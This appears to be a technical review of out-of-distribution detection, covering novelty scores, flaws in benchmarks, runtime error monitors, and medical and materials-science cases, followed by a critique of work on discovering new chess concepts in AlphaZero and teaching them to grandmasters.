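The tests treated one class at a time as normal. When rockets were the normal class, airplanes lay close to them in feature space, and nearest-neighbour distance missed many of the airplanes. Adding the second score reduced missed anomalies by up to 40% relative to the best earlier method on difficult benchmarks. On photographs of manufacturing defects, the AUROC was 0.893, compared with 0.864 for that earlier method. A specialised detector that compares small patches of each image with patches from normal images reached 0.991.

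## What a high novelty score does and does not show

The pet classifier's detector might flag a photograph of an airplane because of the airplane. It might also flag it because of the blue sky, in which case it would flag a cat on a blue blanket too. The score alone does not distinguish these cases. A high score has at least five possible causes, and each needs its own check:

| Cause | Example for the pet classifier | Check |
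|---|---|---|
| A new class | An airplane | Compare it with pet photographs from the same source, with similar lighting and background. Its score should still be higher. |
| A change of appearance | A cat photographed at night | Undo the change, or apply it to familiar photographs, and see whether the score changes with it. |
| A rare but ordinary input | A hairless cat | Collect more photographs from the original source. Similar ones should turn up at a steady rate. |
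| An irrelevant direction | An ordinary cat with an extreme value in a feature that has no bearing on the question | Find the directions that supply most of the score, and see what other inputs with extreme values there have in common. |
| A fault in the test | A blurred cat filed under "new", so that flagging it counts as a success | Search the "new" images for known classes, and the training and reference data for "new" ones. Then correct the sets and recompute. |

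Several causes can apply at once, since a new class often comes with a new background.

When new inputs are rare, most flagged inputs are familiar ones. A threshold that accepts 95% of familiar inputs flags the other 5%. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 photographs show new classes and the detector flags 8 of them. It also flags about 50 of the 990 familiar photographs, so only about one flagged photograph in seven is new. Counting flags can still show that a collection as a whole has changed. In 1,000 familiar photographs, the detector should flag about 50, give or take 7. If it flags 120, something has changed, but the count alone is not enough to identify what.

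### Irrelevant directions

Variation in feature directions unrelated to novelty raises the scores of some familiar inputs and hides real differences. Li and colleagues measured how much this hurts Mahalanobis distance, using the same four ImageNet networks as for their oracle probe. They ran PCA on the features of familiar and new images together and kept 32, 64, 128 or 256 components, whichever gave the highest AUROC. This raised the AUROC by over 10 percentage points on average. For the two vision transformers, it closed nearly all of the gap between Mahalanobis distance and the probe.

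A real detector could not do this, because both steps require the new images. The choice also did not carry over from one kind of new image to another. For one of the transformers, the top 32 components computed with ImageNet-OOD improved detection of ImageNet-OOD images but made detection of textures and of iNaturalist's plants and animals much worse.

The toy encoder with 510 added noise features behaves similarly. For inputs with a colour value of 5, keeping only the shape and colour features raises the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance from 0.54 to 0.87. But a direction that is irrelevant to one kind of novelty may matter for another. If one of the 510 dropped features responds to the next kind of new input, a score based only on shape and colour will miss that input.

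### New classes and new appearances

Testing whether detectors respond to new classes or to new appearances requires images of new classes that otherwise look like the old ones. *ImageNet-OOD* provides 31,807 such images from 637 classes. They come from ImageNet-21K, which was collected in the same way as the 1,000 standard ImageNet classes, and the researchers removed ambiguous classes by rule and by hand.

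They then compared nine scores on 13 networks. The table gives the average AUROC for four of the scores. In the last column, the familiar inputs are sketches of known classes, which a detector of new classes should accept.

| Score | New classes from another source (OpenImage-O) | New classes from the same source (ImageNet-OOD) | Same new classes, against sketches of known ones |
|---|---|---|---|
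| Largest softmax share | 0.846 | 0.798 | 0.464 |
| ViM | 0.889 | 0.798 | 0.318 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.760 | 0.648 | 0.307 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.760 | 0.593 | 0.263 |

ViM beat the largest softmax share by 4.3 percentage points when the new classes came from a different source than the known ones. When they came from the same source, ViM did not beat it, and none of the nine scores beat it by as much as one point. In the last column, every score did worse than chance. The nearest-neighbour novelty score was higher for a sketch of a known class than for a photograph of a new class in 74% of pairs.

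Sketches differ drastically from photographs, so this comparison does not show which change has more effect when both are of similar size. In another experiment, the researchers tried to match the sizes by measuring how far each image was from the nearest ImageNet image, using a separate network trained without labels on other photographs. At similar distances, ViM and two other scores detected artistic renditions of known classes better than photographs of new classes. But the distances depend on the separate network's features. That network was trained with MoCo v2, which normally alters colours during training, so the distances may understate some changes of appearance.

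Zooming in on a single photograph of an ostrich avoids this problem. The classifier stayed 98% confident in the right answer after the zoom, but the share of new-class images that ViM scored as less familiar than the photograph fell from over 99% to 61.6%.

*ImageNet-OOD* also tests the scores on networks with random weights. Blurred photographs still looked novel, noisy ones looked more familiar than normal photographs, and new classes scored around 0.5. The paper calls this a failed sanity check, because an untrained network has learned nothing that could make an input familiar. That seems too harsh for scores with a reference set, since random features preserve much of the image and blur can move an image's features away from those of the stored examples. The comparison is still useful because, if a score separates two sets equally well before training, the separation does not depend on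 the classes that the network learned.

### Known objects in the test images

Some test images that are meant to be new contain objects from known classes. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023), in *In or Out?*, inspected 400 random images from each of the datasets that researchers commonly use as new inputs for ImageNet networks. Leaving out unclear cases, they found such objects in 59.5% of the images from Places, 57.0% from Species, 25.6% from Textures and 2.5% from a set of iNaturalist plants. Some of these overlaps are visible in the labels, such as "hayfield" in Places and "hay" in ImageNet. In other images, the known object is in the background.

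Better networks can score worse on such images. One photograph shows a flying fox with oranges in the background. ImageNet has a class for oranges but not for flying foxes. A vision transformer recognised the oranges with high confidence, so the test counted its answer as an error. A weaker ResNet-50 guessed "squirrel monkey" with low confidence, and the test counted this as a successful detection.

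Even a perfect detector would score poorly on these datasets. If it accepts 95% of familiar images, it will accept about 54% of Species, because 57% of that dataset is familiar. When Bitterwolf and colleagues removed the images with known objects, the share of wrongly accepted images fell by more than half in some cases. It fell more for Mahalanobis distance than for the largest softmax probability, so the contamination had also distorted the comparison between scores.

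NINCO, a set of 5,879 images checked by hand, counts an image as out-of-distribution (OOD) only if it contains no known object. A photograph of a cat next to an unfamiliar machine is therefore in-distribution, and a detector that accepts it is right. *ImageNet-OOD* argues that sets like NINCO are small or come from other sources, which may introduce hidden differences in appearance. Testing on both NINCO and ImageNet-OOD, as *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) does, gives some protection against either fault.

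### A trained class labelled as new

The opposite mistake is to leave supposedly new inputs among the familiar ones. Balachandran tested a detector on scanned documents, with memos as the new class, and got an AUROC of 0.326, far worse than guessing. The network had learned to recognise memos, and the detector's reference set contained them, so the detector's correct ratings of memos as familiar counted as errors. After Balachandran removed memos from both the training data and the reference set and retrained the network, the AUROC was 0.911.

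This fault can sometimes be found without retraining. In Balachandran's 20 comparisons on image networks, removing the suspect classes from the reference set was enough to expose it.

Balachandran also proposes a warning sign for this fault, which appears when a labelled probe reaches an AUROC of at least 0.95 while the better of two standard novelty scores stays below 0.65. The sign appeared in 18 of 20 deliberately faulty tests and in 1 of 32 sound ones. The false alarm came from a CIFAR-100 network with CIFAR-10 as the new data, two datasets whose classes are similar. This was the only one of 24 standard pairs of image datasets to show the sign, so the usual way of building such tests seems to avoid the fault.

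### Decodable but not detectable

With the fault corrected, labelled probes still did better than novelty scores in nearly every setting. Balachandran describes such new inputs as "decodable but not detectable". The detector used 77 numbers describing how a network's features respond when parts of its attention mechanism are switched off. The table compares a probe on these response features with the Mahalanobis distances Balachandran computed on the same features and on the network's ordinary features.

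| New inputs | Probe, response features | Mahalanobis, response features | Mahalanobis, ordinary features |
|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 0.999 | 0.980 | 0.999 |
| Memos | 0.985 | 0.911 | 0.937 |
| Scientific documents | 0.959 | 0.818 | 0.862 |
| Posts about Macintosh hardware | 0.882 | 0.595 | 0.514 |
| News articles (noise added to activations) | 0.918 | 0.799 | 0.940 |

On the same response features, the gap between probe and score ranges from 0.02 for house numbers to 0.29 for the Macintosh posts. For the news articles, Mahalanobis distance on the ordinary features outperformed the probe on the response features. A finding that new inputs are "not detectable" therefore applies only to the combination of features and score that was tested.

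The gap arises because a probe learns from labelled examples which way the new inputs differ, and Mahalanobis distance doesn't use that information. If new inputs have the same covariance as familiar ones, the distance's AUROC for a given set of features depends only on how many standard deviations separate the two groups, not on the direction. The distance also includes ordinary variation in every other direction, which a probe can ignore, as in the toy example with 510 noise features. A high probe score therefore doesn't guarantee that anyone could have built a detector without labelled examples.

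This is one author's study, and its experiments overlap. The 52 tests of the warning sign come from only four trained networks, and the 19 corrected settings cover three architectures and seven datasets. Balachandran also retracts an earlier claim that the gap grows as new inputs become more similar to familiar ones. The correlation was −0.79 when similarity was measured with a novelty score, but −0.035 with an independent measure.

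Li and colleagues also found a gap between labelled probes and Mahalanobis distance on ImageNet networks, which supports the general pattern. The size of the gap and the cut-offs for the warning sign still need testing on other networks.

### Does novelty predict error?

Engineers often use a novelty score to decide when to distrust a prediction, rather than to find new things. Even in the toy dataset, novelty can be a poor guide to whether a prediction is wrong. With a gain of 0.1 for colour and noise of 0.2, an input with a shape value of 2 and a colour value of 10 has a Mahalanobis distance of 4.9, far beyond the 95% threshold, yet the head classifies it correctly practically every time. An input with a shape value of 0.1 and a colour value of 0 is almost at the centre of the training data, but noise makes the head misclassify it 31% of the time.

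In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue that a *runtime monitor*, which rejects unsafe predictions while a system is running, should aim to catch errors instead of out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs. They define a network's scope as the set of inputs it gets right and call all other inputs *out of model scope*.

To see how much the difference matters, they used the known labels to simulate a perfect OOD detector in 54 combinations of network and OOD dataset. When the OOD inputs came from new classes, the detector caught a median of less than 93% of errors, because it accepted every error on familiar inputs. It did worse on changes of appearance and on adversarial attacks (alterations designed to cause errors), where it also rejected many correct predictions. At one level of added brightness, for example, accuracy fell from 93.7% to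 80.4%, so a monitor that rejected all the brightened images would discard about four correct predictions for every wrong one.

The share of errors that a perfect OOD detector catches depends on how common new classes are. A network with 94% accuracy makes 600 errors on 10,000 familiar inputs. If 10,000 inputs from new classes also arrive, the network misclassifies all of them, and the detector catches 94% of all errors. If only 1,000 arrive, it catches 63%.

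The best score for detecting new classes may not be the best for predicting errors. In *ImageNet-OOD*, the largest softmax probability predicted errors better than all eight other scores on every dataset. The largest raw class score was slightly better at detecting new classes (0.805 against 0.798), but only because it ranked misclassified familiar images as more familiar, not because it ranked new images as more novel. An error monitor needs to flag those misclassified images, so it should rank them as less familiar.

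The choice of reference set can reflect this goal too. One of the ResNets that Guérin and colleagues used misclassified 127 of its 50,000 training images, and many of them lay far from the rest of their class. One detector draws a box around the stored features of each class. Leaving misclassified images out of the reference set raised the average share of errors it caught from 75% to 77% and hardly changed how many correct predictions it rejected.

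*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), which deals with aircraft that land using cameras, accepts this argument and calls OOD detection at best a rough proxy for errors. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) proposes a different check, which discards the prediction if the input fails to activate the features the head relies on. An input could pass this check and still contain something new that makes the prediction wrong.

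### Rulers, ink and diagnoses

Medical images often contain artefacts, such as a ruler next to a skin lesion. Anthony and Kamnitsas (2024), in *Evaluating Reliability in Medical DNNs*, trained networks on images without artefacts and tested whether 16 scores could detect images that had them. They also tested whether the same scores could predict wrong diagnoses. The table gives the AUROC of two scores for a ResNet-18:

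| Images and artefact | Score | Detecting the artefact | Predicting a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin, rulers | Largest softmax share | 0.493 | 0.640 |
| Skin, rulers | Mahalanobis | 0.769 | 0.621 |
| Breast ultrasound, annotations | Largest softmax share | 0.558 | 0.663 |
| Breast ultrasound, annotations | Mahalanobis | 0.771 | 0.527 |

Mahalanobis distance was much better at detecting artefacts, but for the ultrasound images it was barely better than chance at predicting wrong diagnoses. To test directly what a change of appearance does, the researchers edited the artefacts out of all 478 images by hand and ran the networks again. Some artefacts had made the network more confident. Some diagnoses were correct only when the artefact was present, and a monitor that checks only for errors would accept them even though the network reached them for the wrong reason.

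This weakens the case for judging monitors by errors alone, because such a network could fail once the artefact stopped coinciding with the right answer. Anthony and Kamnitsas suggest filtering images first by Mahalanobis distance and then by confidence. In their tests, the remaining predictions were more accurate and fewer of the remaining images had artefacts, but the method rejected more images overall.

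An artefact's colour can also affect how well a detector finds it. In *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026) studied networks that classify skin lesions, which are reddish. The AUROC of Mahalanobis distance was 31.5% higher for red ink on the skin than for black ink. They named the effect after an experiment in which people counting passes between basketball players in white often missed a person in a black gorilla suit.

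To rule out other differences between the images, the researchers recoloured the colour charts that appear in some skin photographs, and most detectors still did better when the chart's colour was close to a lesion's. In another experiment, they trained networks to detect enlarged hearts, which look bright in X-rays, and added small squares to the test images. Bright squares were easier to detect than dark ones. When the researchers darkened the hearts in the training images, dark squares became easier to detect. The effect therefore depends on the features the network learned, not only on the artefact.

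In a comparison of 40 detection methods, changing an artefact from lesion-like to other colours lowered the AUROC by an average of 7.1 percentage points for methods based on hidden features and 1.5 points for those based on confidence. The researchers suggest that this is because colour mostly varies along high-variance directions, to which Mahalanobis distance gives little weight. They used colour charts to find the five directions most sensitive to the artefact's colour, and removing these reduced the difference between ink colours. The choice of directions therefore transferred to another artefact, perhaps because both tests involved colour.

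The ink that was harder to detect could still lower the network's accuracy. Purple ink lowered it by 20 percentage points and black ink by 9. Across ink colours, the correlation between accuracy loss and AUROC was only 0.39, and that estimate is uncertain because there were so few colours.

### Distance and coverage in chemistry

Novelty predicts error better in some chemical applications. In *A quantitative uncertainty metric controls error in neural network-driven chemical discovery*, Janet, Duan and colleagues (2019) trained a network on 1,901 metal compounds to predict the energy difference between two arrangements of their electrons. They tested it on 116 compounds chosen to differ from the training data. The average error on these was 8.6 kilocalories per mole, compared with 1.5 on the training data, but 24 of them had errors no larger than the training average.

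A compound's distance in the last hidden layer from its nearest training examples helped identify which predictions to trust. Accepting only the closest 76 compounds brought the average error below 6, and accepting about 30 brought it to 3. Selecting compounds by distance between the original chemical descriptors could not bring the average error below 5.

Janet and colleagues attribute this advantage to hidden-layer distances leaving out differences that don't affect the prediction. The loss of information that prevents the pet classifier's distance score from detecting an airplane therefore helps predict errors on the original target, but it is harmful when the network has also discarded something that matters for the new compound.

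To turn distances into error estimates, the researchers fitted a formula to about 20 of the test compounds. Actual errors then exceeded two estimated standard deviations in 8% of cases, compared with 23% for estimates based on the disagreement among ten separately trained networks. The fitting may explain part of this advantage, because the distances correlated with error size only about as strongly as the disagreement did. For one manganese compound, the estimated standard deviation was 9.4 but the error was about 32, and the other methods also underestimated the uncertainty. Researchers still use the approach. *A latent-space extrapolation grade built into graph atomic cluster expansion foundation potentials* (2026), for example, builds a related measure into models of how atoms interact.

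Materials scientists often test a model on a group of materials they left out of its training data, such as all compounds containing magnesium. Li, Rubungo and colleagues (2024) ran over 700 such tests in *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials*. When they left out one element at a time, a graph neural network predicted formation energy with an R² above 0.95 in 85% of the tests.

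To explain this, they reduced each model's features to a two-dimensional map and estimated how densely the training data surrounded each test material. They counted a material as covered if this density exceeded a fixed threshold.

| Materials left out of training | Share covered by the training data |
|---|---|
| Any element from the fifth period | 93% |
| Five or more elements | 92% |
| Magnesium | 76% |
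| Oxygen | 13% |
| Hydrogen | 13% |

The first row uses hand-designed descriptors, and the others use features that the networks learned. So most magnesium compounds were new by origin but familiar in feature space. The network could predict most of them accurately, so their familiarity was justified for this target, though it may not be for another property of the same compounds. The dogs in the cat, airplane and truck experiment were also familiar in feature space, but misleadingly so.

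Coverage also helped to explain the failures. R² was above 0.9 for the few oxygen compounds inside the covered region but close to 0 for those outside it. But density was related to error only on average, and individual materials in dense regions could still have large errors. A two-dimensional map also distorts distances, so some materials may look covered without being close to the training data in the full feature space.

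Predictions with a poor R² could still be useful. For oxygen compounds, the graph network's predicted energies were consistently too high, but their correlation with the correct values was 0.9, so it could rank the materials. More training data did not always help with materials outside the region the data covered. When Li, Rubungo and colleagues increased the hydrogen-free training set from about 10,000 to a million materials, the average error on hydrogen compounds grew fivefold.

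## Comparing AI and human chess games inside AlphaZero's features

Concepts, like inputs, can be new. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched AlphaZero for chess ideas that human players lack. AlphaZero is a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself. To decide which ideas were new, they compared its games with grandmasters' games in AlphaZero's feature space, so the result depends on what training made those features capture.

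### What AlphaZero learns to predict

AlphaZero's network takes a chess position as input and has two heads. The policy head gives a probability for each possible next move, and the value head predicts the result of the game. Before the program moves, Monte Carlo tree search uses both outputs to explore possible continuations. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) explains that the policy head is trained to match the move probabilities after this search, and the value head to match the final result. All the training positions come from AlphaZero's games against itself.

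AlphaZero trains without human games, but many human concepts can be decoded from its features. McGrath and colleagues fitted linear probes for concepts such as king safety and the threat of checkmate, and compared the results with those from an untrained network, the raw input and random labels. Most concepts became easier to decode over roughly the first ten layers, then levelled off or became harder to decode. Probes could read a measure of "imbalance" between the two sides' pieces from early layers but not from the last layer before the heads. This measure also had almost no weight when the researchers predicted AlphaZero's evaluations from human concepts. These results fit the view that later layers lose information that isn't needed to predict the targets, but much of what those layers compute remains unexplained. Schut and colleagues focused on the final layers because concepts there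 tend to be more complex and are more likely to influence the choice of move.

### From lines of play to concept vectors

Schut and colleagues define a concept as a "unit of knowledge" and represent it as a vector v in the feature space of one layer. They find each vector in four steps:

1. Take positions from AlphaZero's games in which two versions of the program prefer different moves. The versions differ by 75 Elo points, enough for the stronger one to score about 61% against the weaker one. Whatever separates them was probably learned late in training.
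2. Run the search and record the line of play it prefers and one it rejects. Skip pairs that the search rates about equally.
3. Require v·z⁺ ≥ v·z⁻ at every step, where z⁺ and z⁻ are the features of the positions reached in the preferred and rejected lines. Rejected lines that branch off later add further constraints. If the plan works by avoiding something, reverse the inequality.
4. Of all the vectors that satisfy the constraints, choose the one whose entries have the smallest sum of absolute values. Most of its entries are then usually zero.

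A vector of zeros would satisfy these inequalities, so in practice the difference has to exceed some margin. Suppose the margin is 1 and there are two features. At the first step, the preferred line's features exceed the rejected line's by (2, 1), and at the second by (2, −1). The smallest solution is v = (0.5, 0). The second feature gets no weight because it doesn't consistently distinguish the two lines.

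Many of these vectors describe familiar ideas or apply to only one position, so the researchers filtered them twice.

### The teachability filter

The first filter tests whether a weaker network can learn the concept from examples. For each vector, Schut and colleagues collected *prototypes*, other positions whose preferred and rejected lines satisfy the same inequalities. The student was the most recent earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final version on the best move in less than 20% of test prototypes. This requirement removed 97.6% of the concepts.

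They then trained the student to match the final version's move probabilities on some of the prototypes and tested it on the rest. For comparison, they trained a second student on random positions from AlphaZero's games. Students taught with prototypes improved much more, and after 50 epochs they reached a level that took AlphaZero between 10,000 and 250,000 training steps of self-play.

Studying prototypes also helped more than studying random positions when the test positions were random, so some of the benefit must be general, perhaps because prototypes are more instructive. The filter shows that a set of positions is useful for teaching, but it is weaker evidence that the positions share a single idea.

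### Counting the directions that games occupy

Before measuring the novelty of individual concepts, Schut and colleagues looked for layers where AlphaZero's games might contain more than human games. They computed the features of 17,184 positions from each set of games at several layers, and stacked them into matrices with one row per position. The *rank* of such a matrix is the number of independent directions needed to reproduce all its rows. For the toy encoder (x1, 3·x2), the rank is 2 if shape and colour both vary, and 1 if colour is always 0.

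| | Input | Layer 19 | Layer 20 | Layer 21 | Layer 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human games | 730 | 7,857 | 64 | 86 | 6,544 |
| AlphaZero's games | 728 | 8,269 | 64 | 88 | 6,771 |
| Largest possible rank | 7,616 | 16,384 | 64 | 256 | 16,384 |

AlphaZero's games had a higher rank than human games, by about 5% at layer 19, the last layer before the heads, and about 3% at layer 23, in the policy head. The researchers took this to suggest that AlphaZero's games may contain concepts absent from human games, and they searched for new concepts in these two layers. At layer 20, both sets of games occupied all 64 dimensions, so their ranks could not differ.

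The ranks at layer 19 imply that at least 412 independent directions in AlphaZero's games lie outside the span of the human ones. They don't show how many human directions lie outside AlphaZero's span. Stacking both sets of positions into one matrix and computing its rank would answer this. If the combined rank were 8,600, for example, AlphaZero's games would add 743 directions to the human ones, and human games would add 331 to AlphaZero's.

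Schut and colleagues considered whether AlphaZero's positions might simply be more varied than the human ones. They rejected this because AlphaZero's games had a slightly lower rank at the input, 728 against 730. But neither rank could probably have been much higher. There are 12 kinds of piece, counting each colour separately, and 64 squares, which makes 768 combinations. Of these, 32 are impossible because pawns can never stand on the first or last row. A few general inputs, such as the right to castle, bring the total to about 740. The maximum of 7,616 is larger because the input also has room for earlier positions, but with ranks this low, probably only the current board varied. If so, both sets of games nearly reached the ceiling, and the input ranks are weak evidence of which positions were more varied.

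### Other explanations for the gap

The objections in this part are analysis, not published findings. The most important is that AlphaZero's training could produce the gap regardless of what humans know. If a network learned to name dog breeds and we compared its features for equal numbers of dog and cat photographs, the dogs might occupy more directions because the network had learned to tell them apart. That difference would not be evidence of how well vets understand cats. Similarly, AlphaZero's training rewarded distinctions between positions in its own games, but not distinctions that matter only in positions that human players reach and AlphaZero avoids.

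The opposite effect is also possible. *Pursuing Feature Separation based on Neural Collapse for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) plots the features of a CIFAR-10 network trained with sample outliers. The features of familiar images rarely lay in directions that don't affect the head's output, while those of unfamiliar house numbers lay almost entirely in them. Training can also reduce the number of directions that familiar inputs occupy, a problem Yang and colleagues call dimensional collapse. So we cannot predict from theory alone whether AlphaZero's own games should have a higher or lower rank than unfamiliar games of equal quality.

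The rank also depends on a numerical threshold. Computers round numbers, so software treats a direction's contribution as zero when it falls below a cutoff. If positions vary along a direction with a standard deviation of 1 in AlphaZero's games and 0.001 in human games, a threshold between these values would count the direction only in AlphaZero's rank, even though human games also vary along it. As with the low-variance properties in Lampinen and colleagues' networks, a small variance does not mean that the information is missing or unimportant. Reporting the ranks at several thresholds would show whether the gap between them depends on the threshold.

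Sampling may also affect the comparison. Schut and colleagues used more positions than there are features so that the sample size could not limit the rank, but more positions could still reveal more directions. A feature that is active in one position out of 20,000 has a 42% chance of never appearing in a random sample of 17,184. Positions from the same game also resemble each other, so 17,184 positions contain less variety if they come from fewer games. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), the preprint of the study, describes 1,308 AlphaZero games that began from catalogued openings. If the AlphaZero positions came from these games, each game supplied about 13 positions, and the openings were probably spread more evenly than those grandmasters choose. Comparing two separate samples of human games would show how large a gap can arise by chance.

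### The novelty score

The second filter scores each concept vector separately. Like the residual in ViM, the score measures how much of a vector a set of directions fails to reproduce. *Subspace Modeling for Fast Out-Of-Distribution and Anomaly Detection* (2022) uses this kind of error to score single inputs against the training data. Schut and colleagues compute it twice for each concept, using the k main directions of the human games and then the k main directions of AlphaZero's games:

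novelty = (error with human directions) − (error with AlphaZero's directions)

The researchers used the same k for both sets, so the higher rank of AlphaZero's games gave those games no advantage. They accepted a concept only if the score was positive for every k they tried, which removed 27.1% of the concepts that had passed the teachability filter. Of 1,000 initial vectors, 24 would on average pass the teachability filter, and 17 or 18 would pass both.

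For an example with two features, suppose that both averages are zero. In human games the first feature has a standard deviation of 3 and the second 1, and in AlphaZero's games the values are reversed. The main human direction is then (1, 0) and AlphaZero's is (0, 1). Take the concept v = (0.6, 0.8) and measure errors as squared distances:

| Directions used | Human error | AlphaZero error | Novelty |
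|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1 | 0.8² = 0.64 | 0.6² = 0.36 | 0.28 |
| k = 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At k = 1 the concept looks new, even though human positions vary along both features and two human directions reproduce it exactly. For small k, a positive score therefore means that AlphaZero's games vary more in the concept's direction, relative to other directions, than human games do. Human games may still contain the concept. Requiring a positive score for every k makes the test stricter, but a concept can still pass when the human directions reproduce it well, as long as AlphaZero's directions reproduce it better.

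The published formula has a problem with its notation. It obtains the directions by splitting each feature matrix Z into three parts:

Z = UΣVᵀ

Z has one row per position and one column per feature, so at layer 19 each column of U has 17,184 entries, one per position, and each column of V has 16,384, one per feature. A concept vector also has one entry per feature, so only the columns of V can reproduce it. Both the preprint and the final paper use the columns of U, which would be right if the positions were the columns of Z. This looks like a transposed matrix in the write-up and doesn't suggest that the calculation was wrong.

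A bigger concern (again, this is analysis) is that AlphaZero's directions may reproduce a concept vector better even if the concept is old, because each vector satisfies inequalities built from AlphaZero's own lines of play. Schut and colleagues had also found vectors for known human concepts to check their search method. Scoring vectors for known concepts, found from AlphaZero's games in the same way, would show how often the filter accepts an old idea. Without this false alarm rate, the pass rate of almost three quarters is hard to interpret.

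### Games and knowledge

Even if a concept never appears in human games, humans may still know it. A grandmaster may avoid an idea because it is risky or too hard to calculate in the time available. Schut and colleagues note that AlphaZero learns to play optimally, while people also try to exploit an opponent's limited time or energy. They accept that a complex new concept may be closely related to known ones, such as sacrificing a piece for a long-term advantage, but argue that it can still be new in the kind of position where it applies.

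Human play also changes over time. According to *AI Finds A Way* (2026), ideas from game-playing programs have changed how experts approach chess and Go. A concept missing from older grandmaster games might therefore be common in recent ones. Recording when each human game was played would help separate ideas that nobody knew from ideas players have since adopted.

### Controls that would separate the explanations

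The most informative control would use games from a second AlphaZero, trained from different random weights. These games would be just as strong, but the first network would not have played them. McGrath and colleagues found that such runs can play quite differently. In one standard opening, two of four runs gave one reply for Black a probability of 86% to 89%, and the other two gave a different reply 89% to 93%. If the second program's games had a lower rank than the first program's in the first network's features, the first network's training on its own games would explain at least part of the gap in rank between its games and human games.

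Repeating the comparison in a network trained on human games would provide a further test. If human games had the higher rank there, rank would seem to depend on the kind of game a network learned from, and the gap in AlphaZero would no longer be good evidence of superhuman concepts. Maia is a possible starting point. *A Behavior-Based Knowledge Representation Improves Prediction of Players' Moves in Chess* (2025) describes it as a network derived from AlphaZero that learns from Lichess games to predict human moves without search. *Maia-2* (2024) has already applied probes like McGrath and colleagues' to a later version.

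Maia is an imperfect match because it learns from online players of many strengths and predicts human moves rather than search results. Its successors also take a skill level as an input. *Playing Dumb* (2026) keeps Maia-2's weights fixed and measures how its encoding of 172 chess concepts changes with skill level. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) reports that Maia-3 draws on deeper layers at higher skill levels. A comparison would therefore have to fix the skill level and examine several layers. Training AlphaZero's own architecture on grandmaster games would avoid some of these differences.

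An untrained AlphaZero network would be the easiest control to run. A gap between AI and human games in its features could not come from anything the network had learned, so it would point to a difference in how varied the positions are.

### Teaching the concepts to grandmasters

Schut and colleagues also tested the concepts on four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Each grandmaster first attempted puzzles made from prototypes of three or four concepts, then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred lines, and finally attempted new puzzles for the same concepts. The researchers assigned puzzles to the first and last stages at random and did not tell the grandmasters which concept a puzzle illustrated. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

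| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Their combined score rose from 13 of 52 puzzles (25%) to 24 of 51 (47%). Of the 13 concepts, results improved on eight, stayed the same on three and got worse on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a reported standard error of 0.12.

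That standard error seems too small. Each gain is a whole number, and the gains add up to 11. The most even set that fits the reported counts has five gains of 2, three gains of 1, three of 0 and two losses of 1. Its standard error is 0.32, and any other set would have a larger one. The average gain is therefore at most 2.7 standard errors above zero, not 7. An improvement is still likely, but the evidence is much weaker than the published figure suggests, especially since several concepts share a grandmaster.

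The study also had no comparison group. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that puzzle difficulty may have affected the results, and that the examples may have prompted the grandmasters to look for counterintuitive moves in general. They argue that players at this level already look for such moves. Teaching some grandmasters with random positions from AlphaZero's games, the control they used for the student network, would show whether learning depends on the selected concepts. They call the study a proof of concept, which is fair given that it had four participants.

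The study is useful because it doesn't depend on the rank test or the novelty score. It suggests that experts can learn something from the selected positions, but an expert who fails to solve a puzzle may still have known the idea behind it. The grandmasters also called some ideas "something new" and "not natural", which is more direct evidence about novelty.

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural central square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move near Black's king, then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's new position made a later queen sacrifice work, and without it White would have been losing. Provoking a weakness is familiar, but combining it with a sacrifice for long-term advantage was surprising. The grandmaster improved from solving 0 of 4 puzzles on this concept to solving 2 of 4.

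Schut and colleagues admit that it is unclear exactly what the puzzles for this concept have in common. Press and Golubev's *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* (2026) tests this kind of question more directly by asking language models to describe the idea behind a move, then scoring the description by how well it generalises to new positions. The models did poorly when simply asked to explain a move, often because they relied on superficial features of the board. Their scores nearly tripled when the method had them look for properties that appear after one move but not after another, much as Schut and colleagues contrast preferred and rejected lines. A similar test could show whether a description of an AlphaZero concept applies beyond the examples that inspired it.

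### Human concepts in a chess transformer

The problem of using one network's features to judge unfamiliar games also arises in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025). The paper studies human concepts in a 270-million-parameter transformer that plays at grandmaster level without search. The transformer plays far worse at Chess960, a variant that makes memorised openings useless by shuffling the back-row pieces at the start.

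The researchers tested six concepts, such as control of the centre and knights on well-protected advanced squares. They used labelled positions from standard chess and 240 new Chess960 positions labelled by experts. They fitted three kinds of probe: a concept vector like Schut and colleagues', a logistic regression, and a small network that takes as input the features of all the tokens describing the position. The table shows the probes' accuracy in percent, averaged over the six concepts, where guessing gives 50%.

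| Probe | Trained and tested on standard chess | Trained on standard chess, tested on Chess960 | Trained and tested on Chess960 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept vector | 82.1 | 73.9 | 72.0 |
| Logistic regression | 76.5 | 69.3 | 65.3 |
| Small network | 62.5 | 55.1 | 59.5 |

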